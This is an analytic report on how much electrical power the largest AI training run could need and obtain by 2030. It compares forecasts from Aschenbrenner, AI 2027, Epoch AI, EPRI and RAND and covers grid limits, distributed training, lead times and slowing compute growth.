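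A government could also pool the hardware that private companies buy anyway. Epoch AI estimated that a national project could gather 27 million H100-equivalents from the AI hardware already in the United States, worth about $99 billion, and future purchases averaging $230 billion a year. That is about a quarter of what Aschenbrenner expects in one cluster in 2030. The national security argument therefore supports the 100 GW forecast only if a government spends on AI as it would in a major war.

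### Power from natural gas

Aschenbrenner saw power as the tightest constraint on supply, ahead of chips, and thought the United States could overcome it with natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produce about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. That gas could generate almost 150 GW with simple generators, or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which reuse waste heat. He estimated that 1,200 new wells could supply the 100 GW cluster, and that 40 rigs could drill them in ten months. The power plants would cost about $100 billion and take around two years to build.

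His estimate of 1,200 wells is too low by his own figures. At 10 million cubic feet a day each, they would produce a third of the region's current output, enough for 50 to 83 GW. The full 100 GW would take 1,440 to 2,400 wells, which the same rigs could drill in 12 to 20 months. This doesn't change his conclusion that there is enough gas.

Construction time is a more serious problem. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 blog post that reviews his predictions, credits him with recognizing early that power would be the main constraint, but it also reports that the wait for large gas turbines has grown to up to six years. With a six-year wait, a plant that depends on a turbine ordered in late 2026 would not be ready for a cluster in August 2030.

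### The 10 GW developer in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than people by the end of that year. Dean (2025), who estimated the computing capacity this would involve in *Compute Forecast*, expected the leading developer to use about 10 GW by December 2027, out of 60 GW for AI worldwide.

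Dean started from the supply of chips. He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. The main limits on growth would be memory production and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors. The leading developer's share would rise to between 15 and 20 percent. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he accounted for efficiency, assuming that power per H100-equivalent would fall from 1,000 W for new chips in 2024 to 550 W in 2027. At a constant 1,000 W, the same developer would have needed 15 to 20 GW.

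The developer uses only a fifth of its computing for training runs in late 2027, or about 2 GW. It uses 35 percent for research experiments and most of the rest to generate training data and serve customers. Dean's figures for individual models give a similar result. A run from April 2026 to March 2027 uses an average of 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.4 GW, and another in late 2027 uses 2.9 million, or about 1.8 GW. He thought developers might spread their largest runs over two or three data centers.

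The largest training run in *AI 2027* is no bigger than those in other forecasts, despite the scenario's fast timeline. EPRI expects 0.9 to 2.0 GW at the start of 2028, and Anthropic expected 2 GW in 2027. Progress in the scenario is very rapid mostly because AI systems do research, so the developer it describes gives more computing to their experiments and less to training. Dean called this split a best guess. If training kept the 40 percent share he estimated for 2024, it would use 4 GW at the end of 2027.

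The 10 GW total looks realistic so far. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 GW in 2025 and forecast internally that it would reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each at the end of 2026, while Dean's forecast implies about 4 GW for the leader at that point. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, compared with the $40 billion Dean had assumed. Companies are on course to match Dean's power figures through ordinary investment, although he had warned that the figures depended on the scenario's rapid progress.

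Dean did not extend the forecast to 2030, but he expected growth to slow after 2027. By then, AI chips would occupy up to 40 percent of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, so further growth would require new factories. He thought growth in chip production would fall from 65 percent a year to about 25 percent. Aschenbrenner also expected this bottleneck but thought the industry could overcome it with more than $1 trillion of investment in factories.

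A developer with 10 to 12 GW at the end of 2027 would have enough power for Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster, but that power would be spread over many sites and used for many purposes. The developer could try to combine the sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a single 10 GW run could use data centers next to 23 existing gas plants, and Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that distributed training would make the power much easier to find. The developer would still have to give almost all its computing to one model, far more than the fifth Dean expected.

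## How much power one run could be supplied with by 2030

Most of these forecasts estimate how much power developers will want. EPRI's, for example, leaves out limits on supply. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, August 2024) has the most detailed estimate of how much a developer could get. Epoch AI concluded that by 2030 a single American site could provide 1 to 5 GW for a training run, and several sites working together 2 to 45 GW. Its central estimate for several sites was 8 GW, more than the 6 GW it expected the largest run to need.

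AI data centers in the United States have since grown faster than Epoch AI assumed, and RAND has estimated how much more power the country could add by 2030. The share of the total that one developer could devote to one model is harder to estimate.

### The power needed to stay on the compute trend

Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It counted 1,700 W per chip, slightly more than EPRI does, which gives the cluster a capacity of 27 MW. It then assumed that training compute would grow by a factor of 4.1 a year for six years:

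3.8 × 10²⁵ × 4.1⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

This is about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but power grows much less. At past rates of improvement, 1.28 times a year, chips perform about four times as many operations per watt after six years. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles efficiency again. Epoch AI also expected runs to lengthen by 20 percent a year, which triples their duration from 72 days to about 216. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24:

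27 MW × 5,000 / 24 = 5.6 GW

Epoch AI rounded this up to 6 GW. Without rounding at each step, the result is 4.9 GW.

The estimate is sensitive to run duration, since doing the same computation in 100 days instead of 216 would take about 12 GW. Starting from Grok 3 instead of Llama makes much less difference if the run's size stays the same. Grok 3 used 150 MW for 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 500 times as large. With five years of chip improvement, 8-bit arithmetic and the same duration, it would also need about 6 GW. However, Grok 3 was well ahead of the trend that Epoch AI extrapolated from Llama. If growth continued from Grok 3's level, runs would reach 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2030, and one of that size would need about 15 GW.

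### What one site could get

A developer can build a data center next to a large power plant and use the plant's output directly. Epoch AI counted at least 27 American plants with more than 2.5 GW of capacity, the largest being the 6.8 GW Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State. But long-term contracts probably commit much of their output already, and companies have built few plants of that size in recent decades. Epoch AI thought it unlikely that any existing or planned plant could support a neighboring data center of more than 3 GW by 2030.

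A larger site would have to draw on the regional grid. Epoch AI estimated how much power a region could deliver by looking at Northern Virginia, the largest data center hub in the US, where nearly 300 data centers had a combined peak capacity of 5 GW. The growth planned by local utilities would bring this to about 10 GW by 2030. Epoch AI took that as an approximate ceiling for a run in one area, since a larger run would need more power than the entire hub. Its range of 1 to 5 GW for a single site came mainly from projects companies were discussing at the time. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, had said that suitable places for 1 GW existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be difficult.

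Epoch AI calculated that a 5 GW site would need more than 300 days to complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size the trend requires. It later calculated that the longest sensible run is 8.6 months, or about 260 days. In 100 days the site could perform about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a third of the requirement.

Construction since then suggests that 5 GW may be too low an upper limit. Even if the power record for a single site grows at its older, slower pace, it will pass 5 GW around the start of 2029. But this extrapolation assumes that utilities can keep up, which is what is in doubt.

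### What several sites could get together

For a run spread over several sites, Epoch AI estimated how much capacity all American data centers would have in 2030, subtracted what other uses would need, and gave one developer a share of the rest. In 2024, American data centers drew a little over 20 GW on average. Because they typically use about half of their capacity, Epoch AI put their total capacity at 40 GW, of which only about 3 GW was for AI. It assumed that the total would grow by 15 percent a year and the capacity for other uses by 8 percent:

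40 GW × 1.15⁶ ≈ 90 GW for all data centers

37 GW × 1.08⁶ ≈ 60 GW for uses other than AI

This leaves 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the best-equipped company would have a third of it, which was its estimate of Google's share of AI chips in early 2024. It also assumed that this company could use 80 percent of its capacity for a single run:

30 GW × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 GW

Epoch AI's full range is much wider, at 2 to 45 GW, partly because the AI figure is what remains after subtracting one large number from another. A small change in the growth of total capacity therefore has a large effect, as the same calculation shows for other growth rates within the 10 to 30 percent that Epoch AI thought achievable:

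| Yearly growth of US data center capacity | Total in 2030 | Left for AI | Largest run, at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 71 GW | 12 GW | 3 GW |
| 15 percent | 93 GW | 34 GW | 9 GW |
| 20 percent | 119 GW | 61 GW | 16 GW |
| 30 percent | 193 GW | 134 GW | 35 GW |

The result for 15 percent is slightly above Epoch AI's 8 GW because the table rounds only at the end.

Newer data favor the rows below the central one. Epoch AI's assumed path implied about 6.5 GW of AI capacity in the United States at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was probably about 15 GW, half of the worldwide total. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent today. That range is 60 percent higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios. At today's level of electricity production, it equals an average of 44 to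 82 GW. If data centers still use half of their capacity, they will have 87 to 165 GW in total, and Epoch AI's method then gives 7 to 28 GW for the largest run. This conversion is rough because AI data centers run closer to their limit than others, which lowers the capacity estimate, and total electricity production will have grown by 2030, which raises it.

### How much of it one developer could use

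The share of a developer's capacity that could go to one training run is harder to defend than the totals. Epoch AI reached 80 percent by assuming that a developer uses as much computing for inference with each generation of models as it used to train them. If training compute grows fourfold a year, training the next generation takes four times as much computing as inference with the current one, so four fifths of the developer's capacity goes to training. This treats all of a year's training as one run, leaving out experiments, failed runs and smaller models, and it assumes that inference doesn't grow faster than training.

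In its later work for EPRI, Epoch AI described AI's power demand as split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If the largest run gets a third of a leading company's capacity, its share of all AI capacity falls from 26 to 11 percent, and its power falls from 8 to 3.3 GW. If training gets one-fifth, as Dean assumed in *AI 2027*, the run would get 2 GW. With EPRI's newer totals, an 11 percent share would give the run 3 to 12 GW instead of 7 to 28 GW.

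However, Epoch AI points out that companies can give most of a new cluster to training at first and move it to other work afterwards. A developer that badly wanted a 10 GW run could also rent capacity or postpone experiments. The 26 percent is best read as what a determined company could manage for a few months, and the 11 percent as closer to current practice.

### Chips, data and latency

Epoch AI compared power with three other limits, each expressed as the largest training run it would allow. Power supply would allow 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Chip production would allow 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, with a central estimate of 9 × 10²⁹. Training data would allow 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, depending mostly on how useful images and video turn out to be. Latency, the unavoidable delay as data passes through a model's layers and between chips, would limit runs to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

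Epoch AI expected developers to run into limits on power first, then on chips. But it thought power supply might be easier to expand than chip production, because many companies can build power plants, while only a handful can make advanced chips and memory.

### What distributed training changes

The chips in a cluster split each batch of training data. Each chip computes how the model's internal numbers should change to fit its part of the data better. The chips then combine these proposed changes, called gradients, update the model and start on the next batch. In distributed training, every site has its own copy of the model and processes part of each batch, so the sites only need to exchange gradients once per batch.

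Distributed training spreads a run's power demand across several sites, so no single grid connection has to deliver the full amount, though it doesn't increase the country's power supply. The sites need fast private links. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that developers who rely on training over the public internet will gather enough computing power for a leading model this decade.

In October 2025, Epoch AI gave the example of a 10 GW training run split among data centers next to 23 gas plants in the eastern half of the United States. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fiber-optic cable would connect the data centers. The 10 GW could power about 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. That is about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, but a quarter of the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the 2024 study. A run of 216 days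 on chips nearly twice as efficient would make up the difference.

### The network and the loss of speed

The sites lose time whenever they wait for each other's gradients. Epoch AI considered a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, training takes about 1.8 million updates, so the sites have 4.8 seconds for each update in a 100-day run.

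Light needs about 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 petabits (1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits), which take another 190 milliseconds to send over links of 6 petabits per second. The whole exchange takes a little over 0.2 seconds, less than 5 percent of the time spent on each batch, so it would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The delay could be shorter, since the sites can start sending some gradients while they are still calculating others.

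Links of 6 petabits per second have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but they are cheap compared with the data centers. Epoch AI estimated that the fiber would cost about $290 million to lay and the switches $120 million, which together would add less than half a percent to the roughly $90 billion cost of building the data centers. The servers would cost another $150 billion.

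The small loss of speed depends on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research on smaller models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If larger batches didn't work well for the 72-trillion-parameter model, it would need 32 million updates, with only 0.27 seconds for each. Exchanging gradients could then lengthen the run by up to 80 percent, unless the developer installed faster links or did most of the exchange during the calculations. On the other hand, Epoch AI assumed that the whole run consists of learning from existing data, which is harder to split between sites than generating data or letting the model practice tasks. Developers increasingly use part of their computing for these other kinds of work.

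The power supply in the example is less convincing than the network. Epoch AI estimated spare capacity from how much each plant produces over a year. The largest of the 23 plants, in Maryland, generates only 2 percent of what it could. But grid operators keep such plants for hours of peak demand, when the grid may need their full output. In those hours the data centers would have to reduce their consumption or find other power. The spare capacity of the 23 plants also adds up to almost exactly 10 GW, so the example has no reserve. Epoch AI doubts that these plants could spare that much power and uses them only to show that the surrounding regions could probably supply it.

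### From Gemini to 10 GW

Distributed training already works for leading models such as Google's Gemini, though at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI thinks Google trained Gemini 2.5 by dividing each batch between two to four nearby buildings, with a total power of 20 to 200 MW and most likely about 40 MW. A 10 GW run would need 250 times that 40 MW estimate. In May 2025 Nvidia tested the method by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

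*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data center. Nvidia is working on commercial software for communication between data centers, which Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, takes as a strong sign that the technique is becoming common. These cases show that the method works, but not that it works at 23 sites with millions of chips.

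Even if a training run can be split across many distant sites, Epoch AI expects developers to prefer a few large ones. Long-distance links can fail, and engineers would have to schedule the work and recover from errors across all the sites. A developer would also have to get permits from many authorities and find skilled workers in many places. A single large site is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, while a new method that needs constant communication between chips might work only on one site.

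Utilities have reasons to prefer smaller sites. A utility that builds power lines for one very large customer could lose its investment if that customer goes bankrupt or needs less power than planned. The country's highest-capacity power lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 10 GW site would need several of them or its own power plants. Epoch AI expects companies to secure as much power as they can at each site and to combine sites only when they have no better option. For more than 10 GW, it expects clusters of sites with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

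### RAND's estimates of new US supply

In 2026 RAND estimated that the whole country could add 82 GW of net available capacity by 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). RAND started with plans for 300 GW of new generating capacity, about half of it for the grid and half "behind the meter", meaning that the plants supply a customer's site directly. It then subtracted projects that developers will probably abandon, plants that will retire and power that is not reliably available. Of the remaining 82 GW, 33 GW would be on the grid and 49 GW behind the meter.

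The grid figure agrees with earlier work by RAND (2025), which calculated that net capacity would rise by 26 GW, to about 58 GW, if developers completed five percentage points more of their planned projects. That implies about 32 GW at the original completion rate. The larger total in 2026 therefore seems to come mostly from plants that companies plan to build for their own sites, which are less certain. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of its own generation.

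In June 2026, RAND estimated how much capacity reforms could add by 2030:

| Area of reform | Possible gain by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Faster permits and use of federal land | 16–54 GW |
| Faster and fuller use of grid connections | 65–130 GW |
| Better use of existing power lines | 0–7 GW or more |
| Backup generators, on-site plants and reduced demand in emergencies | 11–106 GW |
| Total | 92–297 GW |

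The largest gain comes from grid connections. Many existing plants don't always use their full connection, so a company could add a generator or battery at the same site without waiting for a new connection. The gain from the last area of reform is mostly existing equipment that could relieve the grid in an emergency but can't power a training run for months.

The total is the sum of the four areas, although RAND emphasizes that they depend on one another. For instance, faster permits achieve little if new plants have to wait for a grid connection. Even the lower figure of 92 GW assumes that government and industry carry out reforms in several areas. RAND advises readers to treat the estimates as ranges rather than precise forecasts. The power would serve all growing uses of electricity, including AI.

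### Does power limit AI?

Power could be a real limit because the grid may not have enough spare capacity for new data centers in the hours when it is under the most strain. S&P Global, a market research company, estimates that the United States has about 70 GW of excess generating capacity in those hours and expects little change over the next few years. That estimate already accounts for new plants and retirements, so it can't be added to RAND's 82 GW. Data center developers have requested about 85 GW by 2030, which leaves a deficit of about 15 GW, and S&P Global expects the constraints to be much tighter in practice than this national figure suggests. The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, projects that peak demand from all users will rise by 103 to 197 GW by 2030, which is more than RAND's 82 GW even at the low end.

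*AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* (Mural, Pherwani and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's demand for power is growing faster than the available capacity in some regions, where companies have already delayed projects, bought power directly from private producers or installed inefficient gas generators. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that his company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Transformers and other electrical equipment could also be an obstacle. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) reports that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years.

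Epoch AI accepts that securing power is a major challenge but thinks it is unlikely to slow AI much, partly because power is cheap compared with chips. In its 2024 study, it calculated that building and operating gas plants for a training run would add about 20 percent to the cost of the chips. It expected this to rise to 40 percent by 2030, because chips get cheaper faster than they get more energy-efficient. Developers that already spend hundreds of billions of dollars could afford this. The United States has also built quickly before, adding a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. Still, Epoch AI was unsure how much money could speed up new power lines and grid connections, so its range of 2 to 45 GW doesn't assume that developers pay to speed them up.

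The argument also assumes that the grid has plenty of unused capacity most of the time, because utilities build for the highest demand of the year, which lasts only a few hours. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that existing grids could supply 76 GW of new data centers if the data centers cut their consumption for the equivalent of about 22 hours a year. CFR, a US foreign policy think tank, describes a similar arrangement in which data centers cut their power by 25 percent on average, for two hours at a time and fewer than 200 hours a year. ITIF's *The United States Needs Data Centers, and Data Centers Need Energy* (2025) recommends using the existing grid more efficiently while building more plants and power lines.

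Such an arrangement would take little computing away from a training run. Even if all 200 hours fell within a 216-day run, a 25 percent cut would lose the equivalent of 50 hours of computing, or about 1 percent of the total. In a distributed run, sites with spare power could also take over part of each batch from sites that have to slow down. But as CFR notes, data centers have traditionally promised customers almost uninterrupted service and so have rarely offered utilities any flexibility. RAND assumes that data centers can't reduce their consumption at all, so its figure of 82 GW is cautious if this changes.

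The two sides therefore disagree more about how quickly utilities and data centers will change the way they use power than about how much power exists. Epoch AI is probably right that the country can generate enough for a few very large runs, but that power may not be available at the sites where developers have their chips.

### From national totals to a 10 GW run

A 10 GW run would use about an eighth of RAND's 82 GW of capacity. If all of that capacity went to AI, a developer could supply one model with 21 GW if it had a 26 percent share to use for it, or 9 GW with an 11 percent share. But factories, electric vehicles and other data centers will need part of the capacity.

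RAND expects most of the grid's net growth to be in Texas, while some other regions could add little capacity or lose it as old plants retire. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared 22 possible locations and found that most had only moderate potential. A developer can get around a weak regional grid by spreading a run over several sites, but it can't freely draw on capacity that belongs to its competitors. Most of the 49 GW behind the meter will serve the companies that plan to build it.

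A training run of about 5 GW at one site is plausible by 2030, because it requires only one location with an exceptionally large power supply. For a 10 GW run, a developer would most likely have to connect several sites of 1 to 5 GW and reserve nearly all of their capacity for one model for months.

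## Forecasts in which growth slows before 2030

A shortage of power for a 10 GW run matters only if developers still want runs that large. Every forecast above 4 GW assumes that training compute or the largest clusters will keep growing at close to their recent rates. The arguments against this assumption are mostly about construction times, money and the value of larger models, so working out their implications for power takes a further calculation.

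Two years of slower growth would be enough to change the result. Suppose that power starts from EPRI's trend line of 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, grows 2.6 times a year until the start of 2028 and then 1.5 times a year:

80 MW × 2.6³ × 1.5² = 3.2 GW

That is a third of the 9.5 GW that steady growth would give. Training compute would still increase about 2.4 times a year after 2028, if hardware efficiency and run duration grew at the middle of EPRI's ranges. Other dates and rates give these results for the start of 2030:

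| Growth slows at the start of | To 2 times a year | To 1.5 times a year | Growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4.3 GW | 1.8 GW | 0.5 GW |
| 2028 | 5.6 GW | 3.2 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 2029 | 7.3 GW | 5.5 GW | 3.7 GW |

If growth slows to a factor of 1.5 a year, the slowdown has to begin by about 2028 to keep the largest run below 4 GW. With Grok 3's 150 MW as the baseline, the same slowdown leads to a 5.9 GW run. Developers would probably have no trouble powering a 3 GW run, since a single site could have about that much power by the end of 2027 if the recent pace Epoch AI reports continues.

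### Longer lead times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, argues that large projects slow themselves down. Investors don't know whether a thousandfold increase in compute would pay off, so they are likely to fund it in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold each, and see what the resulting models earn before they fund the next. Each step takes at least as long as its lead time, the time from planning a model to deploying it. Larger steps involve slower kinds of work:

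| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Close to zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new, advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

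Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. When Epoch AI made this estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. If lead times lengthen as estimated, it would arrive around 2035, because the delays from each increase add up.

The later date implies that spending grows by an average of only about 1.5 times a year. If power per dollar stays roughly constant, as EPRI expects, growth in power would slow to about the same rate, which is the rate used in the example above.

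EPRI's central forecast looks difficult on this timetable. At $37 billion per gigawatt, a 9.5 GW cluster costs about $350 billion, which puts it in the last row of the table. If it needed a new chip factory, a manufacturer would have had to decide to build one around 2025. But chip factories serve many customers, and manufacturers can expand for the whole industry before any one developer orders chips for a cluster this large. If a 9 GW cluster needs at most 27 percent of the chips made in 2030, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated, it might not require its own factory.

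The size of the delay is also uncertain. In a later passage, Epoch AI gives the increase in lead time as eight months per tenfold step instead of a year, and says four months is plausible. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, although a data center of that size typically takes up to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay to speed up construction. But Meta's Hyperion data center, planned to exceed 1.5 GW, has a lead time of four to five years, longer than the table suggests for its size.

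The argument applies most directly to a developer's total compute, and a developer can give a larger share of that total to one run. For this reason, Epoch AI thought that training compute might keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years. Developers could keep raising that share for longer. A run of Grok 3's size would have used 8 percent of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If the largest run's share rose from 8 percent to a third, its power could grow 2.6 times a year for about two and a half years while total capacity grew only 1.5 times a year. That would sustain the faster growth from the start of 2028 until after the start of 2030, but leave less compute for experiments or customers.

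Longer lead times had not visibly slowed the leading developers by late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025.

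Part of this growth came from the leading developers' rising share of the world's AI chips, which can't rise forever. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. The computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If computing capacity grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency improves 1.42 times, power grows about 1.8 times. Once the leading developers' share stops rising, their total power can grow only at roughly that rate unless chip production speeds up.

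### Cost and revenue

EPRI regards a slowdown as a question of "when, not if". At the current pace, hardware costs would rise a thousandfold in a decade. Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $500 million to train. If training costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate EPRI cites, the cost of a single run would reach $26 billion by the start of 2030. At Epoch AI's current estimate of 3.5 a year, it would reach $140 billion.

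Companies can keep paying for this only if revenue also grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many businesses are struggling to adopt AI successfully. It warns that if the investments don't produce revenue, companies may cut them sharply, and the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would "slow substantially". *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on how the gap between leading and cheaper models will develop, also notes that exponential growth in compute may not last if revenue from larger models is bounded or grows too slowly.

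*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects that OpenAI's compute will grow at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The projection uses the company's own spending forecast as of 2025, taken from a press report, and assumes that computing per dollar will keep improving at its past rate.

The paper estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities, but not its power demand. It measures ability by time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete, based on how long they take people. In the model, time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of algorithms, and developers need compute for the experiments that improve algorithms. Slower growth in compute therefore also slows improvement in algorithms, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth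 rate of time horizon. Systems that succeed half the time at tasks of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At a success rate of 80 percent, the delay would be seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families but leveled off slightly for the largest models. The researchers do not consider the evidence decisive. Their forecasting model also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute.

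If the model is right, a slowdown could reinforce itself, because customers would have less reason to pay more for AI that improves slowly. That would also give developers more reason to avoid a slowdown. A spending forecast from 2025 is weak evidence about what OpenAI will do in 2029.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the leading developers plan to spend far more than they earn in profit and possibly more than they can raise themselves, but that Anthropic's expansion suggests financing is unlikely to be the "immediate blocker". This makes a shortage of money less likely in the next year or two, but the most expensive clusters would come later.

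### Better models without larger runs

Developers might also stop enlarging their runs because they find cheaper ways to improve their models. The main example is GPT-5, released in August 2025, which used a smaller training run than GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT generations, its pre-training alone would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of existing data.

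Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in compute to changes in post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. From late 2024, they found they could teach models to reason by using reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. This allowed them to cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model trained with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one trained with $200 million and $2 million under the old approach.

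OpenAI could have applied the same post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more experiments, more practice tasks and more time, while Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding. OpenAI chose instead to do as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, so compute grew by at most 1.55 times a year. At the middle of EPRI's ranges, hardware efficiency and run duration together grow slightly faster than that, so the power needed to train a typical leading model would not have grown. Power forecasts instead follow the largest models, which are not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was larger than most of its rivals but did not clearly outperform them.

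Still, Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to resume with GPT-6 and return to its earlier trend, "though perhaps not for long". Developers had been able to scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute because it started from a small share of the total. By one estimate, they were increasing it tenfold every four months, so it would soon use as much compute as pre-training, and any further increase would then require a much larger run. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the prediction.

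The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same change in cost. For OpenAI's o3 model, ten times as much reinforcement learning as for its predecessor o1 might have raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pre-training. Once the two stages are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5:

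(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached this point. The extra compute brings modest gains. Ord estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it reason three times as long, and that an improvement as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. These estimates are rough because Ord derived them largely from charts of a few benchmarks, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of one chart.

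In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He was referring to AI progress, not to training compute or power. His analysis leaves room for larger runs in the meantime, because a 5.5-fold increase would by itself keep compute growing at its trend of 4.2 times a year for 14 months. Reinforcement learning can absorb a great deal of compute, but developers may decide that the gains are not worth the price. Ord expected further progress to depend mainly on longer reasoning when models are in use, which would increase AI's total power demand without making the largest training run bigger.

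Pre-training also faces a shortage of text. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. If this means dividing the growth exponent by three to four, annual growth in compute would fall from a factor of 4.2 to a factor of 1.4–1.6. Gains in hardware efficiency alone would offset most or all of that growth, so power would barely increase. If the slowdown came at the start of 2028, the largest run would stay near 1.4 GW.

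The essay estimates that a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP might need 400 trillion tokens of text if it uses only a small part of its network for each token, as many recent models do. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contains only about 240 trillion tokens before filtering, but developers can repeat the data, perhaps up to five times. Because the text needed grows with the square root of compute, five passes through the entire archive would be enough for about 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the compute trend reaches in early 2028. This limit applies to training on web text alone. Images, video and reinforcement learning could take training further, and Epoch AI's 2024 study put the data limit higher, at 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP or more.

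### Spending in 2026

Investment has so far grown faster than EPRI assumed in one of its scenarios for total AI capacity, in which the large cloud companies increase their spending by 40 percent a year. The four largest, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, had planned more than $320 billion of capital spending for 2025. Growth of 40 percent would have brought that to about $450 billion in 2026, but they planned about $725 billion, up 77 percent on the year before, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware.

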